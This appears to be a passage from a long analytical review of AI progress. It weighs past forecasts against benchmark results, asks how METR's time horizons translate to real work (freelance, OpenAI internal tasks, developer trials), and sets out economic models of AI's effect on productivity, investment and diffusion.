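| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Todd: 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On track in October |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, so most of the panel missed by more than he did. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

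The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, and Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

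Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged low scores. On a benchmark where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% may be much closer to high scores than it looks.

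This record is good evidence against assuming that forecasts of AI progress are usually hype, but weaker evidence that the next forecasts will also be too low. Most of the misses share one cause, the faster progress since 2024, so they are closer to a single surprise than to many independent errors. A forecaster who now adds extra speed to every trend would do badly if the pace returned to normal, just as Todd did badly by assuming it would return halfway.

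### Forecasts of revenue, use and harm

Forecasts of revenue were also too low, though by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (what they would earn in a year at their current rate) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd counts $100 billion by July. One input to such counts has since become less certain. News reports in September widely put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. In October, Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) reported that this figure had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full.

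The correction may not affect Todd's July count, which is older than the $70 billion figure. If it lowered that count by the full $20 billion, the July total would be $80 billion and the forecast would not yet have been beaten. The forecast had still been beaten by the autumn, because OpenAI's corrected $50 billion and the roughly $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic in September add up to $115 billion. Anthropic counts partners' sales in full, but its figure would have to be more than $25 billion lower to bring the total below $90 billion. Todd's conclusion therefore holds, although the date when the forecast was beaten is less certain.

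The correction makes Todd's own revenue forecast look worse. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was $225 billion by the end of 2026, and he already suspected that was too high. OpenAI's revenue then stayed at about $50 billion for two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

"AI 2027" did well on revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, which is less than either Anthropic's figure or OpenAI's corrected one. Its projections of usefulness were worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario projected, mainly because they had overestimated the speedup at the start. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times too long for real research work.

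Forecasts of AI use were a little too low. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. Anyone who raised their economic forecasts because the benchmark forecasts had failed would have been less accurate.

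The commentator Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He argues that people who predicted very fast AI progress have been right, but that their success makes the lack of disruption more puzzling and doesn't automatically make predictions that AI will transform the world more credible. His point is fair for forecasts whose dates have passed. Most forecasts of transformation have later dates, so the lack of disruption so far counts only slightly against them.

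Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, was partly right about AI's ability to read medical scans but wrong about its effect on radiologists. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace them within about five years. Ten years later, by his count, regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, but the profession is still growing. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against AI regulation, reports his two explanations, neither of which concerns AI's accuracy. Cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and did nothing but read scans.

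Predictions of catastrophic harm are the hardest to score. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock's claim that nearly all predictions by people who expect an AI catastrophe have been wrong. Neither Marcus nor Mock lists dated forecasts with their results, as Todd does for benchmarks, so readers can't check how many of the predicted dates had passed. Many predictions had no date, and the scenario in "AI 2027" places its catastrophe around 2030.

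A record of extinction forecasts would also be lopsided, because nobody would be left to mark one as correct. Anyone looking back would see that humanity had survived, whether the yearly risk had been one in a million or one in a hundred. People can publicly check forecasts of smaller events on the way to a catastrophe, such as when AI will first automate a company's research or how much damage AI-assisted attacks will do in a given year. "AI 2027" contains many forecasts about timing, so its forecasters could work out that progress had been running at 65% of the predicted pace.

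## From test tasks to tasks at work

Hinton misjudged the future of radiologists partly because he thought of their job as a single task, reading scans. Readers of METR's chart can make a similar mistake if they treat success at test tasks as success at a job. A result's *external validity* is how far it holds for tasks outside the test.

METR's time horizon results could be wrong for real work in two ways. AI may be worse at real work than at METR's tasks, in which case the measured horizon would be too long. AI may also improve more slowly at real work, in which case the measured trend would be too steep. Each possibility needs its own evidence, because a model could be 30 times worse at work than on the test and still improve just as fast.

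### What test tasks leave out

METR's task instructions have to include everything needed, because the people and agents attempting a task have never seen the problem before. An employee who fixes a bug usually knows why the code looks the way it does and who depends on it. This knowledge saves a lot of time, which is why METR's contractors were so much slower than the people who maintained its code. An agent that joins a company is in the contractors' position, so it may do work that would take a contractor ten hours but save the firm's own engineer only one hour.

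Goals at work are also vaguer. METR's tasks need a precise goal so that a program can score the result. In a list of differences from real work, which Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that this reduces the need for sensible value judgments. The situation in a METR task also rarely changes unless the agent changes it. At work, Understanding AI points out, a task is often connected to other people's work, and the goal can change partway through.

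Mistakes have little consequence in most of METR's tasks. An agent that deletes the wrong file, notices and restores it can still earn a full pass, while at a company the deletion might outweigh the rest of its work. Some newer benchmarks do penalise errors. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), a single invented citation reduces an assignment's score to zero on the main measure. Another benchmark in the same article, AA-AnalystAgent, tests work with real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, a stricter requirement than answering correctly once.

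METR's tasks are too similar to one another to show how much each of these differences matters. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for features that make a task easier for AI than its length would suggest. Only one feature, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, was statistically significant, and only barely and on a single measure. The author still expects such features to matter, and suspects they matter more outside a suite of automatically graded software tasks.

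*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that the time a task takes a human probably isn't enough to explain how difficult it is for AI. It proposes recording several attributes of each task, including the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to finish it. This cost would include the hours people spend correcting an agent, which a time horizon leaves out.

### Fields with shorter horizons

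METR found in 2025 that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. This figure is approximate, because METR worked mostly from published benchmark scores and rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. The gap is still too large to ignore, especially since much office work consists of clicking through programs designed for people.

The ratio is also old. The best software horizon was then about 110 minutes, the figure *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) gives for OpenAI's o3. At a ratio of 40 to 100, the computer-use horizon was one to three minutes. The software horizon has since grown to about 40 hours. If the ratio had stayed the same, the computer-use horizon would now be 24 to 60 minutes.

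No newer horizon for computer use is available to check this, only newer scores. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a benchmark of computer use. Converting that score into a horizon requires knowing how long the tasks take people. An 89% success rate on two-minute tasks would imply a much shorter horizon than the same rate on two-hour tasks.

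### Programs and people as judges

A program can check whether code passes its tests, but a software project's maintainers also have to be able to read the code and build on it. METR compared these two standards in its August 2025 study *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its code passed all the developers' tests in 38% of cases. METR's reviewers then read the code and judged that none of it was ready to merge into the projects. Common faults were missing tests, missing documentation and messy formatting.

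The code still had some value. METR estimated that someone could make a passing solution ready to merge in 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task. But somebody had to read all of the code, including the code that had passed the tests.

One model and 18 tasks are enough to show that the two standards can give very different results, but too few to establish how large the gap usually is. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentioned a further study, based on SWE-bench Verified, whose results were published in March 2026. Maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed nearly 300 pieces of AI-written code and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automatic tests. Unlike a human programmer, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviewers' comments, so this result probably underestimates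 what they could do with feedback.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, applies the stricter standard by grading AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%. IBTimes UK reported that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two new models, came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost per task. The tasks differ from those in METR's study, so these scores are only loosely comparable with the 2025 score of zero. Still, sceptics can no longer argue that AI code passes tests but is never good enough to merge. About half the changes should still be rejected, so a team that uses the code needs someone who can recognise which ones.

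*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on work outside software. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animated videos, architectural drawings and computer games. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

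In October 2025 the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Many submissions were incomplete or contained files that would not open. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score grew more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Marcus had expected Mythos Preview to score below 20%, and Claude Fable 5.2, released six months after his prediction, scored about twice that.

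GPT-6 Astra's result also shows that the level of a model's time horizon on software tasks carries over poorly to other work. Its horizon on METR's tasks was about 40 hours. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as in the invented example used earlier to explain the logistic curve, it should complete about 75% of software tasks that take 11.5 hours. On freelance projects with a median length of 11.5 hours, it succeeded about 21% of the time.

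In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on its capabilities index. This pass mark doesn't show how close the models came, but it is the one that matters to an employer who wants to hand over a task completely.

The judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update were designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose them because they matter for automating AI research, and models remained weak at both. A likely reason, according to Newsroom America, is that reinforcement learning works well when a program can immediately check whether an answer is right, but is hard to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

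METR rated the newest models higher at designing evaluations, even though no model had produced a useful design. Work can improve a great deal before any of it is good enough to use, so a count of useful designs would have stayed at zero and shown no progress.

METR had found the same contrast inside AI companies earlier in the year. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents there could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. These projects included rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws and making code faster. The agents were significantly weaker when they had to make strategic judgments or anticipate an opponent.

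### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

All these comparisons use tasks that somebody selected for a test. OpenAI has published data on the tasks its researchers give to coding agents in their work.

OpenAI's first report, published in September 2026, covered January to July. OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts the records, to judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need to do them. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

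Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better, since messy, open-ended work is the hardest to classify. It also makes the success rates less certain. If a fifth of all tasks had an unclear outcome, a 46% success rate on the rest could mean that agents succeeded at anywhere from 37% to 57% of all tasks.

Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours. A success in OpenAI's September data can therefore mean that an agent and a researcher finished the task together, whereas METR's agents get no such help.

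OpenAI changed its method for the second report, of 18 November, and described the new figures as covering tasks that agents complete on their own. It estimated that between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Because the method changed, these figures do not form a single trend with those in the September report.

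Success also varied widely by type of work. The table includes two figures from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
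| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

The 25% for inference code is surprising if AI does best wherever a program can check the answer, since engineers can test this kind of code. This may be because the code has to fit into a large existing system, so the context the AI lacks matters more than the difficulty of checking. OpenAI's figures do not separate these two factors, and the inference tasks may also have been longer.

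With differences this large, the average depends heavily on which tasks people hand over. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Progress could look faster than it was if researchers learned which tasks agents do well and stopped giving them the others.

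A change in the mix of tasks could also hide progress. Suppose agents succeed at 50% of routine tasks and 10% of open-ended ones, and 90% of the tasks they get are routine. Their overall success rate is 46%. Half a year later they succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 30% of open-ended ones, but researchers now trust them more and only 40% of the tasks are routine. The overall rate is still 46%, although the agents have become much better at both kinds of work. OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated higher-level and longer tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

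The data also exclude the work that researchers never delegate to agents. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of agents' output. A 46% success rate on delegated tasks therefore does not mean that agents could do 46% of a researcher's job.

Even so, the researchers find the agents useful. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae. But the results need careful checking, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, according to TechRadar.

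### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam uses these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to make the most detailed argument that time horizons overstate what AI can do at work. Google DeepMind had published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. From the two companies' data, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google.

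Naam compares these figures with horizons estimated from scores on the capabilities index, using the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in either the "AI 2027" scenario or an extension of METR's chart. He concludes that forecasters should now rely on data from real work.

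A rough fit of METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's published success rates for the two groups of tasks gives a similar result. The fit treats tasks in the first group as 2 hours 50 minutes long and tasks in the second as 5 hours 40 minutes long.

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

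The 80% figure for October matches Naam's, although he used more of the data and adjusted it. But the 50% horizon grew almost four times as fast as the 80% horizon, because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the curve flatter. Whether AI at OpenAI is keeping up with the benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

The 80% horizon is also the less certain of the two. The rough calculation extrapolates from tasks of two to eight hours to get an estimate of 16 minutes. And some of the researchers' requests are bound to be ambiguous or impossible, or to fail because a tool breaks, which limits the success rate even on very short tasks. Naam adjusted for this and reports that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much, but it changes the rough calculation a lot. If 10% of requests were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon on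 the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes in October instead of 16, and its doubling time would be about 9 months instead of 19.

Part of the 33-fold gap arises because the task lengths are based on people with different knowledge of the work. METR's times come from skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while a task at OpenAI may be estimated at the pace of someone who knows the code. Naam accepts that specialists could be up to ten times as fast as METR's programmers, which would leave a gap of just over threefold. METR found a 5- to 18-fold difference on its own software, which would leave a gap of about two- to sevenfold. That range comes from a few problems at one organisation, so it may not apply to OpenAI.

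This correction matters for judging whether METR measured its own tasks correctly. For an employer who wants to know how much staff time an agent saves, the shorter, uncorrected horizon is the right one, because the staff know the code.

OpenAI's estimates of task length could also be wrong. As with METR's human times, a constant error would shift the horizons but not their growth rate. An error that changed between March and October, or a change in what researchers delegate, would affect both the horizons and their growth rate.

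After all these corrections, agents still do worse at work than would be expected from METR's horizons. The estimated gap ranges from about twofold to about fortyfold, depending on the success rate and on whose hours are counted. Results from the freelance projects and Epoch AI's tasks also indicate a gap. A 40-hour horizon is therefore not equivalent to a week of an employee's work.

### Whether the growth rate carries over

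The growth rate of time horizons has better support than their level. In METR's 2025 comparison, horizons for computer use were much shorter than those for software but grew about as fast. *WeirdML time horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a different benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take people. Those tasks are also graded automatically, so the result shows only that the trend does not depend on METR's set of tasks. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence, because people judged the results and most of the work was not programming.

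OpenAI's 50% horizon is the closest thing to a direct test, and its doubling time of roughly five months is not far from the 4.3 months that METR measured for models since 2023. But the OpenAI estimate rests on two data points seven months apart, from a company whose staff are unusually good at using AI, so it is a weak basis for a general rule.

METR found an exception in Tesla's driver-assistance system, which had improved far more slowly than language models had at mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. If it does not, forecasts for those tasks based on the software trend will become less accurate every year.

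Naam points out that exponential growth quickly closes large gaps. A hundredfold gap takes about seven doublings to close, and his 33-fold gap would take about five. If the 80% horizon at work doubled every 4.3 months, agents at OpenAI would reach the benchmark-based estimate of nine hours in less than two years, but if it doubled every 19 months, they would need about eight years.

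## From faster tasks to economic growth

How much an AI agent raises a country's output depends on how much of the economy consists of tasks the agent can do and how much cheaper it makes them. Capability charts such as METR's don't show either quantity. Even if an agent could do every task METR's chart implies, output would not grow by the same factor as the agent's time horizon.

Economists combine the two in a short formula:

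productivity gain ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If AI can take over tasks that account for 10% of all costs and do them for 20% less, the economy saves 2% of its costs and can produce about 2% more with the same people and machines. People who forecast an AI boom usually put large numbers into this calculation and justify them with the capability trend.

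### Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66%

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the formula to estimate what AI would add to US productivity over ten years. One study he used estimated that AI could help with tasks worth 19.9% of the economy. Another, on computer vision, suggested that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of such tasks within the decade, leaving tasks worth 4.6% of the economy. He based the cost saving on experiments in which AI tools cut the labour needed for writing and customer support by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so he reduced the saving to 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

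Several of these inputs are now out of date because AI has improved. The 27% came from early AI tools that drafted text or suggested replies while a person did the rest. An agent that completes a four-hour task alone saves much more time when it succeeds, although its failures and the time people spend checking its work reduce the average saving. The 23% came from systems that a company had to build separately for each visual task, whereas one language model can serve thousands of different tasks. The resulting 4.6% also looks low, because AI was already assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, though AI can assist with a task that isn't profitable to automate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept Acemoglu's two factors but took their values from newer studies, in which AI affects more occupations and has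 a stronger effect on them.

Using larger numbers in Acemoglu's calculation doesn't by itself produce explosive growth. If AI affected 20% of output and saved 30% on it, the gain would be 6%, nine times his figure. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.6% a year, which would be very good for a rich country but not unprecedented.

A more basic objection is that the formula covers only savings on work people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claimed to cover all of AI's economic effects but set aside the most important ones, especially its effect on research. A cost saving raises output once, while faster research raises growth every year. The essay suggests that productivity growth might double if large amounts of computing power could produce discoveries in more fields. Doubling it from 1% to 2% a year would leave productivity about 10% higher after ten years than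 it would otherwise have been, more than 15 times Acemoglu's gain. The essay has no measurements showing that this is happening, but anyone who cites 0.66% as an upper limit has to assume that it won't.

### Bottlenecks, and what removes them

The formula also works only for fairly small changes. When AI makes one part of a job much faster, the other parts begin to limit how fast the whole job can go:

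speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Here *s* is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and *k* is how many times faster it makes that share. Suppose AI does 60% of a job ten times faster. A 100-hour job then takes 40 hours for the unchanged part and six for the rest, so the whole job goes about 2.2 times faster. The unchanged part now takes up 87% of the time. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only another 5.4 hours, and even an infinitely fast AI would make the whole job only 2.5 times faster.

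| Share of the job AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

The calculation is too strict in assuming that a worker needs all parts of the job in fixed proportions, because people can do more of whatever takes less time. METR's Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose they had spent half their time coding, and each piece of code still required the same amount of other work. Code output could then at most have doubled, however fast the AI was. Since it rose eightfold, they must have found uses for code they would not have written before.

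Kwa's central estimate is that eight times the code let a researcher produce about 2.5 times as much research. The true figure would be lower if AI writes longer code to do the same thing, or if much of the new code is barely useful. He gives examples of this from METR, where people now redo a project's whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check.

Economists call the ease of replacing one input with another the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes infinitely fast, the total speed-up in Kwa's equations is at most 2 times at an elasticity of zero and 4 times at 0.5, with no limit at 1. A forecast of AI's economic effect can therefore depend heavily on a number that nobody has measured for most occupations.

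Economists who expect explosive growth accept the limit for any given *s*, but they expect *s* to rise as AI becomes more capable. In the table, moving from the middle column to the right-hand one makes little difference for a job that AI covers only 60% of, while moving down the rows makes a large one. Longer time horizons should move jobs down the rows, because AI can then do tasks it could not do before.

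If *s* reached 100% across the economy, growth could speed up. Today a country that builds more machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If AI could do all the work, extra output would pay for more chips, the chips would run more AI workers, and those workers would produce still more output. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, suggests that companies could reach 100% by paying people to record themselves doing whatever parts of a job remain and training the next model on the recordings.

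The mathematics of this reply is correct, so the disagreement is about whether *s* can get close enough to 100%. Raising it from 90% to 99% means removing nine tenths of the remaining human work, and the last tasks are likely to be those hardest to record or those the law reserves for people. The growth economist Chad Jones gave a Hoover Institution talk on whether AI can accelerate growth over the next two decades or bottlenecks sharply limit it.

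Small economic effects today don't show how large AI's effects will eventually be. If AI can do 10% of a job, doing that part instantly makes the whole job only 11% faster. An economy on its way to full automation would therefore look at first much like one where automation will stop at 60% of tasks.

### What happened to programmers' output

Software is the most advanced use of generative AI so far, so a large effect on output should appear there first. METR's 2025 trial directly measured how AI affected developers' speed. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. AI slowed them down by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

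*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three earlier experiments at companies and found the opposite effect. The 4,867 developers in them completed 26% more tasks with an assistant that suggests code as they type. Less experienced developers gained the most, while METR had recruited experts working on projects they knew well, so both results may be correct for the developers studied.

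METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. The speedup of roughly 20% that people take from this trial is based on only the ten returning developers.

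The true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred others. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

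*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a sign of the same bias in METR's data. AI shortened tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% where developers had predicted it would help substantially. If developers can partly tell which tasks AI will speed up, a trial that loses those tasks will underestimate the effect. METR considers its data only very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

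A trial of single tasks also can't show what happens when a whole company changes how it works. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief ordered a doubling of productivity, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to code). The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, and ten months later the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order.

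He and colleagues attribute only part of the doubling to AI. When they compared each developer only with coworkers in the same month, they found a 1.46-fold increase, their main estimate. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising as the developer used it more. However, developers chose when to start, so the most motivated may have used AI heavily and also improved for other reasons. Using two stricter statistical methods, the researchers found increases of only about 14 to 18%, one of which was not statistically significant. They think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

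The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. But each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though some damage could take longer to appear. The study also cannot show how much the extra code was worth to the company or its customers.

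Acemoglu's formula uses the saving left after paying for the AI. Spending on Claude Code, one of the company's tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and more than tenfold per pull request.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer one year earlier, and found that the increase in output shrinks at each stage from writing code to releasing finished software.

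| Measure of output | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The bottleneck formula gives a plausible interpretation. Releases would rise by 30% if AI made one part of the work 2.8 times faster, that part had taken about 36% of the time, and the rest was unchanged. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing.

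Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's calculation, in which an elasticity below 0.5 would mean that Anthropic's researchers wrote code more than 23 times as fast as before. AI research may have more use for extra code than ordinary software does, since a researcher can run many experiments without releasing anything to customers. Or much of Anthropic's extra code may have little value, in which case the estimate of 2.5 times as much research is too high.

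Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps on four large app marketplaces has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. More of the new apps failed to attract a small audience. They may be worse, or users may need time to find them, and the data are not enough to separate these explanations.

These results probably understate the benefit, because the study excludes most software that companies write for their own use, and a single release can contain more improvements than before. But a 180% rise in coding still means far less than a 180% rise in useful software. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises managers to look for the stages where people spend too much of their time and ask how AI can ease them.

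### An investment boom and a productivity boom

AI's effect on productivity is still hard to find in national statistics. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effect has been small so far. US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the speedup came before generative AI had spread, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists still think large and persistent productivity effects are likely in time. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before the autumn's models were released.

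AI investment, by contrast, is very large. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection of $10.3 trillion in investment from 2025 to 2032. Relative to the size of the economy, that would exceed the railway, highway and telecommunications booms.

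Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to measure the effect of the increase in data-centre spending since mid-2024. He estimated that it raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Rising AI share prices also made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brings the combined effect to 0.6%. Furman stresses that this result comes from one model, and his calculation deliberately leaves out any productivity gains. He believes those gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

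Neither the 0.3% nor the 0.6% shows that AI makes anyone more productive. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether it later stands empty or doubles its customers' output. The building boom raises demand for workers and materials, whereas higher productivity would raise the amount the economy can supply. With the economy already near full employment, some of the extra demand just pushes up interest rates and displaces other projects. Private investment excluding data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP to 16.1%.

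The spending does show what investors expect. On a conference call hosted by The Capitol Forum, Jessica Wachter described working backwards from companies' AI investment to the rise in productivity that would justify it. She treats the investment as firms catching up with a productivity boom that has essentially already happened, but grants that people can make mistakes. Her method can estimate how large a boom investors are betting on, but it would be circular to use their bet as evidence that they are right. Their expectations are also not independent of the capability trend, since Wall Street is among the closest readers of METR's chart. An analyst who counts both the chart and the investment as evidence for a boom may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

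AI companies' revenue is better evidence, because it comes from customers who have tried the product. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of about $115 billion a year, or about 0.3% of US GDP, though some of their customers are abroad. US data-centre spending is about seven times that revenue, but many of the data centres also serve other companies and ordinary cloud computing.

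Revenue also doesn't measure productivity gains. If AI saved customers only as much as they paid for it, their net saving would be zero. If each dollar saved them three dollars' worth of work, the net saving would be $230 billion, or about 0.7% of US GDP. The ratio of three is invented to give a sense of scale. AI could already have produced a gain as large as the one Acemoglu expected over ten years, and economists might still struggle to separate it from normal fluctuations in productivity. The small signs of a gain so far are therefore poor evidence that his estimate will hold.

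### How quickly organisations can change

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into actual use, including the organisational changes this requires. The standard historical example is electricity. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that manufacturers had arranged their factories around a large central engine, which drove every machine by belts. Electric motors made a different layout possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the factory. The new methods took hold only after 1914–1917, more than 30 years after the first power stations opened.

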